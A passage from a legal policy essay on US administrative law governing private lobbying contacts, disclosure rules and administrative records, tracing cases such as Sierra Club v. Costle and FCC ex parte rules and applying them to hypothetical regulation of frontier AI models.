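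| Whether a new proceeding would be useful | It would be "a gesture of futility" |

The court therefore upheld the decision against PATCO. A good argument for this flexible approach is that if every private contact voided the decision, a party that expected to lose could have a friend take one of the deciding officials to dinner and then demand a new hearing. PATCO would have won a new hearing because of its own supporter's misconduct.

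Courts undo a decision only if the private contact comes to light and the judges consider it serious enough, which weakens deterrence. Someone whose private approach works and stays secret keeps the benefit. If the approach fails and later comes to light, its failure gives the court a reason to let the decision stand. Influence is also hard to prove, since much of the evidence is in the official's own mind and courts presume that officials act honestly.

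Officials also have little to fear. All three FLRA members and the agency's chief legal adviser knew about the dinner, yet PATCO first learned of the matter from the Justice Department's declaration. Edwards called Applewhaite's failure to change the subject an "indiscretion". Robinson complained that the court had delivered "a mild chiding where a ringing condemnation is in order".

Prompt disclosure can repair much of the damage. In a 1992 case that Edwards discussed in his FERC opinion, FERC officials had met industry representatives and put summaries of the meetings in the record. The court held that this cured any possible prejudice, because the other side had a chance to respond. An official who receives an improper call about an AI model can likewise put a summary of it in the record, which takes far less effort than a special hearing months later.

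### Pressure from Congress

Gailmard, Ho and Krass write in *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication* that members of Congress devote enormous amounts of time and energy to pressing constituents' cases before agencies. The House report counted public officials as interested persons, so a private letter from a senator to the person deciding a formal case can breach the ban in section 557(d). The section does not, however, let an agency withhold information from Congress.

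Public pressure is a different problem from private contact because the other side can see it. *The Pillsbury Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tuttle, 1966) dealt with an antitrust case against Pillsbury, a flour company that had bought two competitors. In an interim ruling, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had declined to treat a large combined market share as sufficient proof against the company. In 1955, while the case was still pending, a Senate subcommittee questioned the FTC's chairman, Edward Howrey, about that ruling. Senator Estes Kefauver said he was "rather shocked and surprised" by the Commission's approach.

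Howrey withdrew from the case, telling Kefauver that the questions had "delved too deeply" into his thinking as a judge. Other officials who had attended did not withdraw. One of them, Earl Kintner, later became chairman and wrote the 1960 decision ordering Pillsbury to give up the businesses.

The Fifth Circuit set the order aside without finding that the senators had changed anyone's mind. The court held that Pillsbury was entitled to the appearance of impartiality as well as the fact, and that the questioning had destroyed that appearance. The judges did not bar the FTC from deciding the case again, since time had passed and most of the commissioners had been replaced. But the ruling came more than 14 years after Pillsbury had bought the first of the two businesses.

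*Pillsbury* rests on the constitutional right to due process and predates section 557(d) by a decade. Later courts have cited it with approval but have seldom gone as far. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Considerations in Member Involvement in Executive Agency Actions* (2025) traces how those courts narrowed the ruling, mainly by asking whether the pressure reached the person who made the decision. In *Koniag*, a 1978 case about land claims in Alaska, the D.C. Circuit ruled that congressional hearings had not tainted the decision, because none of the officials questioned there had made it. The court still invalidated the decision because a committee chairman had sent a letter to the Interior Secretary, who did make it. In *Kiewit*, a 1983 case about barring a company from government contracts, the same court upheld the agency's decision. A senator had contacted the agency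 repeatedly, but never the official responsible.

Henderson (1994), in *ATX, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation*, shows that a decision can stand despite heavy pressure from Congress. Frank Lorenzo, who had controlled Eastern Air Lines during a period of repeated safety problems, wanted a licence for a new airline. At least 125 members of Congress wrote to the Transportation Secretary to oppose him, and one testified at the licence hearing. The Secretary replied that he could not discuss the merits, and the department put the letters in the record, where Lorenzo's company could answer them. An official then refused the licence in a 75-page order based on evidence about the safety and management of Lorenzo's earlier airlines.

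The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, although Henderson found the congressman's testimony troubling. She warned that a court might infer improper influence if an official suddenly changed course or gave weak reasons. This approach protects careful agencies, but an official who gives in to pressure can still write a thorough justification. Henderson cautioned that even a record capable of supporting the result would not excuse every case of pressure.

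Courts apply a separate test when a decision is neither a trial-type case nor a general rule. In *D.C. Federation of Civic Associations v. Volpe*, opponents of a planned bridge in Washington said a congressman had threatened to withhold money for the city's subway unless the Transportation Secretary approved the bridge. The D.C. Circuit held that such a threat would invalidate the approval if it played any part in the decision, because Congress had not made subway funding a relevant factor.

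That reasoning could matter for AI decisions that the ban on private contacts does not cover. Suppose the chair of a budget committee threatened an agency's funding unless it kept a particular model off the market. The developer could challenge the resulting order even if no statute required a formal hearing, but it would have to prove that the threat had affected the decision. A company fighting an export-control order would have no administrative record to use as evidence.

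### Which statutes trigger the ban

Section 557(d) applies only when another statute requires a hearing on the record. A statute that merely requires a licence does not trigger it. Section 558(c), the APA's provision on licences, leaves the type of hearing to other laws. It requires written notice and a chance to comply before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw a licence, except where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An agency worried about a dangerous model would probably rely on that exception.

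Congress often requires a "hearing" without adding "on the record". The Supreme Court largely settled what this means for rulemaking in *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973). The Court held that a statute allowing an agency to make rules "after hearing" did not require a trial-type process, and that the agency could limit the parties to written submissions.

The appeals courts disagreed about when an adjudication requires a formal hearing. In *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978), a case about a nuclear power station's discharges into the sea, the First Circuit presumed that a "public hearing" had to be formal unless Congress indicated otherwise. The Seventh Circuit presumed the opposite in *City of West Chicago v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1983), and held that a company's licence for radioactive material did not require a formal hearing. In *Chemical Waste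 Management v. EPA* (1989), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's choice of an informal hearing because the agency's reading of the statute was reasonable. The First Circuit adopted that approach in 2006 and gave up its earlier presumption.

The D.C. Circuit's approach relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If a new AI statute said only "hearing," a court would now have to decide for itself what Congress meant. Barczewski (2024) suggested in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* that Congress might respond to the ruling by writing more specific statutes.

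A developer that wanted a formal hearing could argue that *Loper Bright* revives the First Circuit's old presumption, but the government would probably have the stronger case. The 1973 Supreme Court decision and the Seventh Circuit's presumption both came before *Chevron*, so overruling *Chevron* does not weaken them, and Congress has had decades to learn which words require a formal hearing. *Loper Bright* also left in place earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron*. It therefore removes the agency's power to settle whether a statute requires a formal hearing, but probably does not change the usual answer. It does not affect the meaning of section 557(d), on which the D.C. Circuit had already refused to defer to FERC in 2004.

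### Which AI decisions the ban covers

The ban covers hardly any current decisions about releasing AI models. No statute requires a hearing on the record before the NSA designates a covered frontier model, CAISI reports on its tests or the White House asks a company to delay a launch. Is-informed letters are exempt from the ban. A private call to the officials responsible for any of these decisions would not breach section 557(d), even if a competitor made it the day before the decision.

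The ban covers a Commerce Department case to fine a developer for breaching an export-control order. It would also cover a contested FTC complaint that a developer had misled customers about a model's safety, because the FTC decides such cases through formal hearings. In both cases, the agency judges what a company has already done rather than deciding in advance whether a model is safe to release.

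Whether the ban applied to decisions under a future licensing law would depend mostly on the law's wording. It would normally apply if the law required the agency to decide each application "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing," but probably not if the law required only "a hearing." Even with the full phrase, the ban might not apply if the agency could rely on the exemption for tests or the one for military functions.

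The APA also exempts any matter that a court will later try afresh, on both the facts and the law. Suppose Congress let an agency order a model off the market but gave the developer a new trial before a judge. Competitors could then lobby the agency in private without breaching section 557(d), and the model might be unavailable for months before the trial.

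## Disclosing lobbying contacts while general rules are being written

The ban in section 557(d) does not cover ordinary general rules, such as a requirement that every developer test its models for hacking ability. A developer's lobbyists may meet the officials drafting such a rule, and the APA does not require anyone to report the meeting. Some agencies do require disclosure. Those requirements grew out of court decisions between 1959 and 1981, in which judges first tried to restrict private lobbying on general rules and then largely gave up.

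### The Channel 2 case

In the 1950s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, assigned television channels to cities by rule. In March 1957 it moved Channel 2 from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis, Missouri. The D.C. Circuit's *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States* (1959) describes how Harry Tenenbaum, whose company wanted the channel in St. Louis, had lobbied for the move. He spoke to the commissioners one by one in their offices, took each of them to lunch at least once, and gave each a turkey in both 1955 and 1956.

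Ten days before the decision, Tenenbaum also sent each commissioner a letter arguing that Channel 2 would reach 166,700 more homes in Illinois if it broadcast from St. Louis. The letter addressed his opponents' main argument, which was that the move would deprive Illinois of its fair share of television service. The deadline for replies had passed seven weeks earlier, and the opponents could not challenge his figure because they did not know about the letter.

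The court had already upheld the FCC's decision once without knowing any of this. Testimony to a House subcommittee in 1958 revealed the contacts, as well as private approaches by companies on the Springfield side. The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court, which sent the case back.

The FCC argued that private approaches did no harm in a rulemaking. The Justice Department disagreed, and the court sided with the Department. It held that the proceeding, whatever it was called, had settled "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege", and that basic fairness required the FCC to do that in the open. The court also reasoned that a party could not make arguments off the record when the FCC's own deadline for comments barred it from making them on the record.

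The court threw out the decision and ordered a hearing into every private contact. Its reasoning would apply to an AI rule that handed out something scarce. For example, if an agency used a rule to divide a fixed number of early-access places among competing companies, private lobbying by one of them could invalidate the result.

### The attempt at a general ban

Eighteen years later the same court went much further in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The FCC had restricted the films and sports that pay-cable channels could show, to keep popular programmes on broadcast television. The judges learned that companies had lobbied the commissioners privately throughout the rulemaking, and ordered the FCC to list the contacts. The list ran to more than 60 pages and included almost every party to the case.

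Many of the meetings took place between the end of oral argument before the FCC, in October 1974, and the adoption of the first rules in March 1975. In those five months, FCC personnel met with broadcasters about 18 times, with cable companies about nine times, and with film and sports interests five times each. They had no meetings with the public-interest groups in the case.

The list gave little idea of what anyone had said, though one FCC bureau reported that broadcasters had described the kind of regulation they "could live with". The judges thought the public debate was "a sham" if the companies had kept their real positions out of their public comments and the FCC had relied on the private versions. They said they could not tell how much the meetings had changed the rules, but they considered even the possibility of one record for the public and another for insiders "intolerable".

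They therefore set out a general procedure. Before an agency publishes a proposal, its officials may talk to anyone and usually don't have to disclose the conversations unless the agency bases its action on what it learned. After publication, officials involved in the decision should refuse to discuss it with interested private parties. If a conversation happens anyway, a summary must go into the public file immediately so that others can comment.

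Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but thought the court's ban was too broad. The pay-cable rules favoured some businesses over their competitors, with a lot of money at stake, so he accepted treating them like the assignment of Channel 2. He would have limited the ban to rules of that kind.

Other judges on the court took up his objection within months, in a case that the advocacy group Action for Children's Television brought against the FCC. The group had asked for rules on advertising and programmes for children. The FCC's chairman met broadcasters privately, and the agency then decided to rely on their promises of self-regulation. The court upheld this because nobody had been competing for a particular privilege, the FCC had explained its decision, and an earlier chairman had met the advocacy group too. The judges held only that the *Home Box Office* procedure did not apply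 to past proceedings, but they made clear they would also limit it in future. They asked where the demand for a complete record would stop, and whether an official would have to summarise every newspaper editorial he read or take a lie-detector test to show that his summaries were accurate.

In 1978 the Supreme Court further weakened the basis for a general ban. The D.C. Circuit had overturned a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel even though the agency had followed every procedure the APA required. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC*, the justices reversed that ruling and told judges not to impose their own ideas of proper procedure on agencies. Courts could still enforce the Constitution and statutes, but they could no longer require an agency to log its meetings merely because they thought it wise.

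### Coal, the Senate and the President

A decision three years later, about air pollution, still largely governs private contacts in rulemaking. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited the sulphur dioxide that new coal-fired power stations could emit to 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units of heat. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) believed that the agency had been about to set the limit at 0.55 pounds, but backed down after what EDF called an "ex parte blitz" by the coal industry.

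The public comment period closed on 15 January 1979. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the EPA then received almost 300 more written submissions. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) said most of them arrived after a draft with the stricter limit leaked. EDF counted 138 from outside government, at least 30 of them from coal or utility representatives. Another 53 came from members of Congress, and EDF said that 22 of these passed on industry material or argued the industry's case. The EPA put all the submissions in the docket but did not announce that it was accepting late comments.

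EDF also objected to nine meetings, all held after the comment period.

| Date in 1979 | Who met | What went into the docket |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | White House staff and senior officials from several departments | Summary and handouts, on 30 May |
| 5 April | EPA, the coal association, the utilities' lawyers, EDF and others | Detailed minutes and handouts |
| 23 April | Senator Robert Byrd, the head of the EPA, a presidential assistant and coal association officials | Summary, on 1 May, with a copy to EDF |
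| 27 April | EPA staff, White House advisers and other agencies | Description and handouts, on 1 May |
| 30 April, morning | President Carter, his staff, senior officials and the EPA | Nothing |
| 30 April, afternoon | EPA and White House staff | Short memorandum, on 30 May |
| 1 May | EPA staff, at a White House technical briefing | Description and handouts, on 30 May |
| 1 May | EPA and Senate committee staff | Nothing |
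| 2 May | Senator Byrd, the EPA, the Energy Department and the coal association | A 49-word memorandum, on 1 June |

EDF learned of the two unrecorded meetings from an official's calendar, which it obtained through a freedom of information request after the EPA issued the rule. Records of some of the other meetings reached the docket too late to help opponents much. A court had ordered the EPA to finish the rule by 1 June, the same day the agency filed its 49 words about the second meeting with Byrd.

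Judge Patricia Wald, writing for the court, upheld the rule. She considered when each late contact took place, who made it, what it contained and how fully the EPA had disclosed it. She refused to label them all "ex parte" because the term implied that they were improper. Under the Clean Air Act, the court could overturn the rule for a procedural error only if the EPA would probably have written a significantly different rule without the error.

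The late documents did not meet that test. EDF could not name one that was vital to the EPA's case and that EDF had been unable to answer. Its best example was the coal association's data on how much coal a stricter limit would affect, presented at the meeting on 5 April. But EDF challenged the data at that meeting and sent the EPA a detailed rebuttal two weeks later. The coal association's figures were also within five percentage points of the EPA's own.

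The statute did not forbid the meetings either. Wald reasoned that unelected officials who make general policy owe much of their legitimacy to being open to the people their rules affect. Talking to an industry could also produce useful information and make a rule easier to enforce. She recognized that a company could evade the docket by giving officials its evidence orally. The Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to base a rule on any information or data outside the docket, so the agency would sometimes have to record a conversation of central relevance to the rule. But she let the agency judge which conversations those were.

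The meeting with the President raised a constitutional question. Wald held that a President and his staff must be able to supervise the agencies under him, and that the EPA did not have to record this particular meeting because it had not based the rule on any information from it. She acknowledged that a President could therefore privately push an agency towards one of several results that the evidence would support, and no court would know. But she said due process may require an agency to put a White House conversation on the record when it directly concerns the outcome of an adjudication, and this limit matters for decisions about individual AI models.

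Byrd, then the Senate majority leader, had stated his views on coal strongly, but Wald found no persuasive evidence that he had threatened the EPA or pressed it to consider anything irrelevant. The case therefore differed from *D.C. Federation v. Volpe*, in which a congressman had allegedly withheld subway money to get a bridge approved.

The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) suggested that the ruling's acceptance of contacts after the comment period might have greater implications than the pollution standards, even though those standards affected coal use across the country.

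### What the law requires now

No general law forbids private contacts during an ordinary rulemaking or requires officials to log them. Congress considered extending the 1976 ban to such rules and chose not to, and courts have followed *Costle* ever since. An agency may still have to disclose a contact for one of four reasons:

- The statute behind the rule requires it, as the Clean Air Act sometimes does.
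- The agency's own regulations require it. *Sangamon* shows that a court can throw out a rule if the agency seriously breaks its own procedures and harms a party by doing so.
- The rule settles competing private claims to something valuable, in which case due process may require openness.
- The agency relied on the information, so that a court could not properly review the rule without it.

A rule requiring every frontier developer to test its models would normally involve only the last of these. The developers could lobby the agency until the day it issued the rule, and *Costle* would help their critics less than it helped EDF, which at least had a statute that confined the EPA to its docket. A new AI agency would have no such restriction unless Congress put one in the law creating it.

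### How the FCC makes lobbyists report their meetings

The FCC responded to *Home Box Office* by writing rules on private contacts, and it kept them after the courts stopped requiring them. The rules divide proceedings into three categories. In exempt proceedings, anyone may talk to the commissioners without reporting it. In restricted proceedings, which include trial-type cases, a party must send its written arguments to all the other parties and give them a chance to attend any meeting. General rulemakings are "permit-but-disclose" proceedings, in which private meetings are lawful but anyone who presents arguments to the FCC at one must file an account of it. *Restricted proceedings*, a section of the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), makes the restricted category the default for any proceeding the FCC has not placed in another.

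The FCC applies these rules to any "presentation", meaning a communication directed to the merits or outcome of a proceeding. As under section 557(d), a lawyer may ask when the FCC will vote without reporting it, but she has to report the contact if she adds that her client needs a decision by June.

The eCFR's *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* requires her to file a memorandum that names everyone who took part and summarises the data and arguments she presented. A list of topics is not enough, and one or two sentences usually aren't either. She can cite the page or paragraph for points her client has already made in writing instead of summarising them again. She must also file any document she showed to officials. She has two business days to file, and must send copies to the officials she met, who can ask her to correct mistakes.

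Suppose that an AI agency copied these rules, and that it had proposed mandatory testing for any model scoring above 50% on a benchmark of hacking tasks. An imaginary developer, Northgate, meets one of the agency's commissioners on a Friday to ask for a higher threshold. It might file this:

> **Ex parte presentation, Docket 27-104, Testing of Frontier Models Before Release**
>
> On Friday 5 March 2027, Dana Ruiz and Paul Okafor of Northgate met Commissioner Helen Marsh and her adviser, Tom Bell. Nobody else took part. Northgate asked the agency to raise the testing threshold from 50% to 70%. Ms Ruiz said that four of Northgate's five models score above 50%, but that only one of them has broken into a simulated company network without human help. Mr Okafor estimated that testing would delay each release by six weeks and cost $3 million. Northgate also repeated its objection to outside laboratories,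 made on pages 12 to 15 of its comments of 11 January. We attach the slides we showed. We ask the agency to withhold slide 6, which describes an unfixed way around a model's safeguards, and have filed a public copy without it.

Northgate would have until the end of Tuesday 9 March to file. A competitor could then point out that the simulated network was unusually well defended, or a researcher could dispute the six-week estimate. If Northgate wrote only that it "discussed the proposed threshold, consistent with our written comments", the filing would break the rules and give them no specific claims to respond to.

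The dangerous detail on slide 6 stays confidential, but the public can see that the slide exists and roughly what it concerns. This is a workable answer to the worry that disclosure would help attackers. However, Northgate wrote the filing, and the memorandum only has to cover the arguments Northgate presented. If Marsh hinted that she would settle for 60%, the hint might not appear.

The FCC also bars lobbying shortly before a vote. About a week before each public meeting, it issues a Sunshine notice listing the matters it will vote on. As the Federal Register (1997) explains, nobody may then make a presentation on a listed matter, even with the other parties present, until the FCC releases its decision or takes the matter off the agenda. This quiet period begins the day after the notice and prevents a company from making a last-minute claim that its opponents have no time to answer.

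The ban has exceptions, including a large one that lets commissioners and their staff ask a company for information. The company must file its account the same day, and others have until the end of the next business day to reply in writing. If Marsh called Northgate on the Thursday before a vote, Northgate's competitors would have until Friday night to read the filing and respond.

Two other provisions would need care in a law about AI. The disclosure rules cover presentations by members of Congress and other federal agencies only if they are of substantial significance and clearly meant to affect the result, and FCC staff then write the summary. An agency that shares jurisdiction with the FCC has a broader exemption. The FCC must disclose new facts from such an agency only if it relies on them, and it may not rely on them if the other agency objects to disclosure. Applied to AI, this second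 provision would stop a regulator from basing a testing rule on secret findings from the National Security Agency, but the regulator would not have to disclose that the two had talked.

The other provision lets the FCC and a party talk freely, without disclosure, when that party is the only one in the proceeding. This makes sense for a routine application that nobody opposes. If an AI agency used the same rule for release licences, a developer applying alone could negotiate its model's safety conditions in private, even though the people at risk from the model would have good reason to want to know about them.

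### Weak filings and light penalties

For years the FCC required a filing only when someone presented new data or arguments. Lobbyists decided for themselves whether they had done so, and many concluded that they had not. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined hundreds of filings from four FCC rulemakings. Most appeared to comply. The FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) repeats some of the GAO's examples of filings that did not. One did not identify the organisation that attended the meeting or what it discussed. Another relied on a research report without attaching it.

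The GAO's larger complaint was that FCC staff were telling some well-connected lobbyists which items were coming up for a vote before the public was told, so those lobbyists knew when to ask for meetings. A company without that information might ask for a meeting only after the quiet period had begun. Disclosing meetings does not address this advantage, because a lobbyist can report every meeting accurately and still have chosen the best time for each.

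In 2011 the FCC began requiring a filing after every oral presentation, whether or not it contained anything new. AT&T had objected that summaries of old arguments would be repetitive and burdensome. Another telephone company, Qwest, saw no evidence of widespread violations and suggested that the FCC enforce its existing rules instead. It added that companies already had a reason to file full accounts, since the FCC could base a favourable decision only on what was in the record. That gives a company reason to report its good arguments, but less reason to report threats, offers of compromise, or claims that a competitor could easily refute.

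The FCC rejected a proposal that its own staff should write the summaries, as officials do at some other agencies. It thought the companies could describe complicated technical arguments more accurately, and that staff had better uses for their time. A bar association had also warned that officials who had to write up every meeting might hold fewer of them. These reasons are reasonable, but having the companies write the summaries leaves the official's side of the conversation largely unrecorded.

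Penalties were the weakest part of the system. Two commenters told the FCC that violations were widespread and that it punished them inadequately or not at all. The agency responded by giving its Enforcement Bureau the power to fine violators and promising to publish complaints and their outcomes online. It declined to make exclusion from the proceeding a routine penalty, because doing so would deprive it of needed information. Exclusion would be an even bigger problem for an AI regulator, because so few companies build frontier models that excluding one would make it hard to write a sensible testing rule.

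The FCC also put off a decision on whether lobbyists should reveal who pays for their advocacy. Some commenters worried about grassroots groups that took money from the industry. Without a requirement to disclose funding, a group that opposed an AI testing rule could file a full and accurate account of its meeting without revealing that a developer had funded the group.

### From bans to disclosure at other agencies

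*Home Box Office* also prompted the Administrative Conference of the United States to study private contacts. In 1977 the Conference's *Ex parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* advised against a general ban. It recommended that agencies put written messages about a proposal in a public file and experiment with ways to disclose important conversations. The Conference doubted that disclosure could ever give everyone a full chance to reply. A general rule may interest thousands of people, and guaranteeing each of them a chance to answer every argument would turn the rulemaking into a trial.

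By 2014 agencies had run those experiments, and ACUS asked every agency that makes rules to adopt a written policy. It said that after publishing a proposal, an agency should disclose every substantive conversation with outsiders, including who took part, when and where they met, and what they said. Either officials or their visitors could write the summary, but the agency would be responsible for making sure it was adequate. An agency with too many requests for meetings should consider holding a public one. If an agency wanted to rely on significant new information that arrived after comments had closed, it should disclose the information and consider reopening the comment period.

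The recommendations are not binding, but they influenced at least one agency with a strict ban, the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads. Its predecessor decided in 1977 that a private conversation about a rule was "just as improper" as one about any other case, and the policy lasted four decades. In the Federal Register's *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (2017), the Board proposed to allow such conversations if the participants disclosed them, citing *Costle*, the 2014 recommendation and its own experience in two rulemakings for which it had suspended the ban.

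The first of these concerned the performance data that railroads must report. Board staff met with companies from late 2015, wrote the meeting summaries themselves and generally put them in the docket within two weeks. The Board then revised its proposal substantially and asked for comments on the new version. The second concerned competition between railroads. Companies met with individual Board members and had two business days to submit their own summaries.

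The Board concluded that the meetings had taught it things about a highly technical subject that written comments had not. Its evidence is encouraging but limited, because the Board was judging its own experiment and the praise it quoted came from a railroad and a large shipper that had both obtained meetings. The best evidence is the revised data proposal, because everyone could see and comment on the changes before the Board made a final decision. An AI agency could use the same sequence for technical questions such as how to measure a model's hacking ability.

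### Before the proposal appears

All these systems start late in the rulemaking process. The FCC's disclosure rules for an ordinary rulemaking apply once it publishes a proposal, and even the *Home Box Office* ruling did not cover earlier conversations. ACUS advises agencies not to restrict conversations before a proposal at all. In 1995 the Clinton administration told agencies to drop any rule that limited these early contacts, except for simple requirements to disclose their time, place, purpose and participants.

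There are good reasons for this. Officials who know little about a technology will write a better proposal if they first talk to the people who build it, and the public can also comment on the result. But by then the agency has usually chosen its general approach and spent months on it. If Northgate had persuaded officials to start with a threshold of 70%, it would never have needed to meet Commissioner Marsh. Critics would see a proposal for 70% and might not know that anyone had considered 50%.

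Access at this stage can also be very uneven. Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied about 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants and found that, before the rules were proposed, industry had far more contact with the agency than public-interest groups did. This gave industry many more opportunities to shape the proposals. Frequent contact does not prove influence, however, since the EPA needed technical data that only the factories had.

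An agency can reduce the problem without limiting anyone's access. ACUS notes that agencies may list early contacts in the published proposal or add them to the docket when it opens. An AI agency could go further and require its staff to keep a log of these contacts from the day they start work on a rule. Commenters would then know which companies helped shape the proposal and could ask what those companies wanted.

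### Why lobbying reports do not fill the gap

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 may cover these early conversations, since it applies to lobbying of senior executive officials as well as Congress, whether or not an agency has published a proposal. Companies that employ lobbyists must report every quarter roughly how much they spent on lobbying, who their lobbyists were, what issues they lobbied on, and which houses of Congress and federal agencies they contacted.

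The act does not require them to name the officials they spoke to, give the dates of meetings or describe what anyone said. Northgate's report might show that it spent $900,000 in the first quarter and lobbied the AI agency about "testing of frontier models". A reader could not tell whether Northgate had asked for a higher or lower threshold, or whether it had made a false claim about a competitor. The report would also arrive after the quarter ended, possibly after the agency had decided.

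The act can miss the most influential people. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if he makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of his working time for the company on lobbying over three months. Few chief executives meet this test. Andy Jassy of Amazon did not become a lobbyist under the act when he spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about Fable 5 in June 2026, and Amazon did not have to list the conversation in its quarterly report. If a proceeding had been open under rules like the FCC's, he would have had to file an account of what he told Bessent within two business days.

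## Open dockets, the administrative record and government secrecy

The meeting summaries that the FCC requires go into a public docket. They are more useful there than in a lobbying report, because the agency has to justify its decision from the docket and a court reviews the decision on much the same material. No law requires an agency to keep such a docket for a decision about an individual AI model. Keeping one would also be difficult, because some of the evidence could help attackers or reveal a company's secrets.

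### How a docket limits private influence

Suppose that after meeting Northgate, the imaginary AI agency raises its proposed testing threshold from 50% to 70%. It has to explain the change, and under the Supreme Court's ruling in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. If the best support for 70% is something Northgate's lobbyist said over lunch, the agency can either put her claim in the docket, where researchers can challenge it, or try to defend the number without it.

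Courts have applied similar reasoning to test results. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent back pollution limits for cement plants because the EPA disclosed the details of its tests only after issuing the limits. Manufacturers therefore could not check the measurements for errors beforehand. An agency that set a threshold for AI models from unpublished benchmark scores would face the same objection.

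The strictest model is section 307(d) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1977 for a list of major air pollution rules. The EPA must open a docket containing the data behind a proposed rule by the day it proposes the rule, and the published notice must explain how the agency obtained and analysed the data. It must add public comments promptly, and add later documents as soon as possible if it considers them centrally relevant. After a public hearing, the record stays open for 30 days so that people can rebut what they heard. When the EPA issues the final rule, it must answer every significant comment and explain any major change from the proposal.

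Section 307(d) also exposes some pressure from inside the government. If the EPA sends a draft to the White House budget office for review, it must docket the draft, other agencies' written comments and its own replies. Readers can compare the versions before and after the review. But the statute excludes these documents from the record for judicial review. The public may therefore learn that another department wanted a weaker limit, while the court decides the case without that evidence.

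Open dockets are weakest at recording conversations. The EPA may not base a rule on anything outside the docket, but it largely decides for itself which conversations are important enough to write up, as *Sierra Club v. Costle* showed.

### What a reviewing court sees

Courts can also review decisions that never had a docket. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), residents of Memphis challenged Transportation Secretary John Volpe's approval of a six-lane highway through a city park. Congress had forbidden such routes unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. Volpe had made no formal findings, and his lawyers defended the approval with affidavits prepared for the lawsuit. The lower courts accepted the affidavits, but the Supreme Court held that judges must instead review "the full administrative record that was before the Secretary" when he decided, and it sent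 the case back. Volpe later declined to approve the route, and the state never built the highway through the park.

Volpe's approval was an informal decision about a single project, much like an order about a single AI model. Unless an exemption applies, as one did in June 2026, the agency has to produce its file on such an order and cannot defend the order with reasons its lawyers thought of afterwards.

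But the agency assembles the record, usually after somebody sues. The record should contain everything the deciding officials considered, directly or through their staff, including material that counts against the decision. Courts presume that it does. A challenger who says a document is missing needs clear evidence that it exists and reached the people who decided. Getting permission to question officials under oath is harder still. *Overton Park* allowed it where an agency had left no explanation, but if officials made findings at the time, the challenger needs "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

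The deliberative process privilege protects internal advice, including drafts, recommendations and other discussion before a decision, so that staff will speak frankly. It does not normally cover plain facts or the final decision. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), a case about fishing rules, the D.C. Circuit held that privileged discussions are not part of the administrative record, so an agency does not have to list the ones it leaves out.

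This privilege does not usually cover documents that a company sends the government to lobby for itself. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court considered papers that Indian tribes had sent to the department about water rights. It refused to treat them as internal documents because the tribes were seeking water that other users also wanted. By that reasoning, an AI developer's written warning to the government about another developer's model would not be privileged, though an official's memo on how to respond probably would be.

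### How a private call drops out of a complete record

Imagine that Congress has given an agency the power to withdraw AI models, subject to ordinary court review. On Monday a competitor of Northgate, an AI developer, calls the agency's deputy head and says that Northgate's model can be tricked into writing attack code. The deputy asks the testing staff to look into it without mentioning the call. The staff confirm the flaw on Wednesday and write a memo recommending withdrawal. Northgate gets a day to respond. On Friday the head of the agency orders the model off the market, citing the test results.

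The record contains the results, Northgate's reply and the order, but not the memo, which is privileged. Nobody wrote down the call, so the agency's lawyers can honestly certify that the record is complete. The results are accurate, so they support the order. Northgate never learns why the agency tested its model that week and not the caller's, though both may have the same flaw. It also can't make the showing of improper behaviour it needs to question the deputy, because its best evidence would be the unrecorded call.

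Challengers sometimes get past this obstacle because of something an official discloses. In March 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the census would ask about citizenship, and said that the Justice Department had requested the question to help enforce voting rights law. Three months later, during a lawsuit, he added a short memo to the record. In it he disclosed that he had been considering the question since soon after he took office and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it.

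A judge then ordered the department to complete the record, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found by five votes to four that the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". The majority also thought that the judge had allowed officials to be questioned too early, and that only the newly added pages had justified it.

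### Evidence that is unsafe to publish

An open record is harder to defend when publishing the evidence could cause harm. Evidence about a frontier model may include how the developer trained it or which customers will get it first. These details may be trade secrets, and a federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1905. The evidence may also include the exact prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, or a flaw the model has found in software that millions of people still use.

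Most of this does not need to be secret from the developer. Northgate knows its own training methods, and it cannot fix a weakness without seeing it. Intelligence is harder to share. If officials have a report that foreign hackers are already exploiting Northgate's model, showing Northgate the report might reveal how the government got it, but Northgate cannot dispute the report without seeing it.

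Agencies and courts have several ways to disclose part of a record.

| Tool | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted version | Public knowledge that the document exists, and whatever is safe to read | Any check on the hidden parts, which may be larger than they need to be |
| Index of withheld items | The number, dates and types of documents, and a reason to challenge for each | The contents; the agency also writes the descriptions |
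| Protective order | A real test of the evidence by the other side's lawyers and experts | Public scrutiny, and often the help of the company's own engineers |
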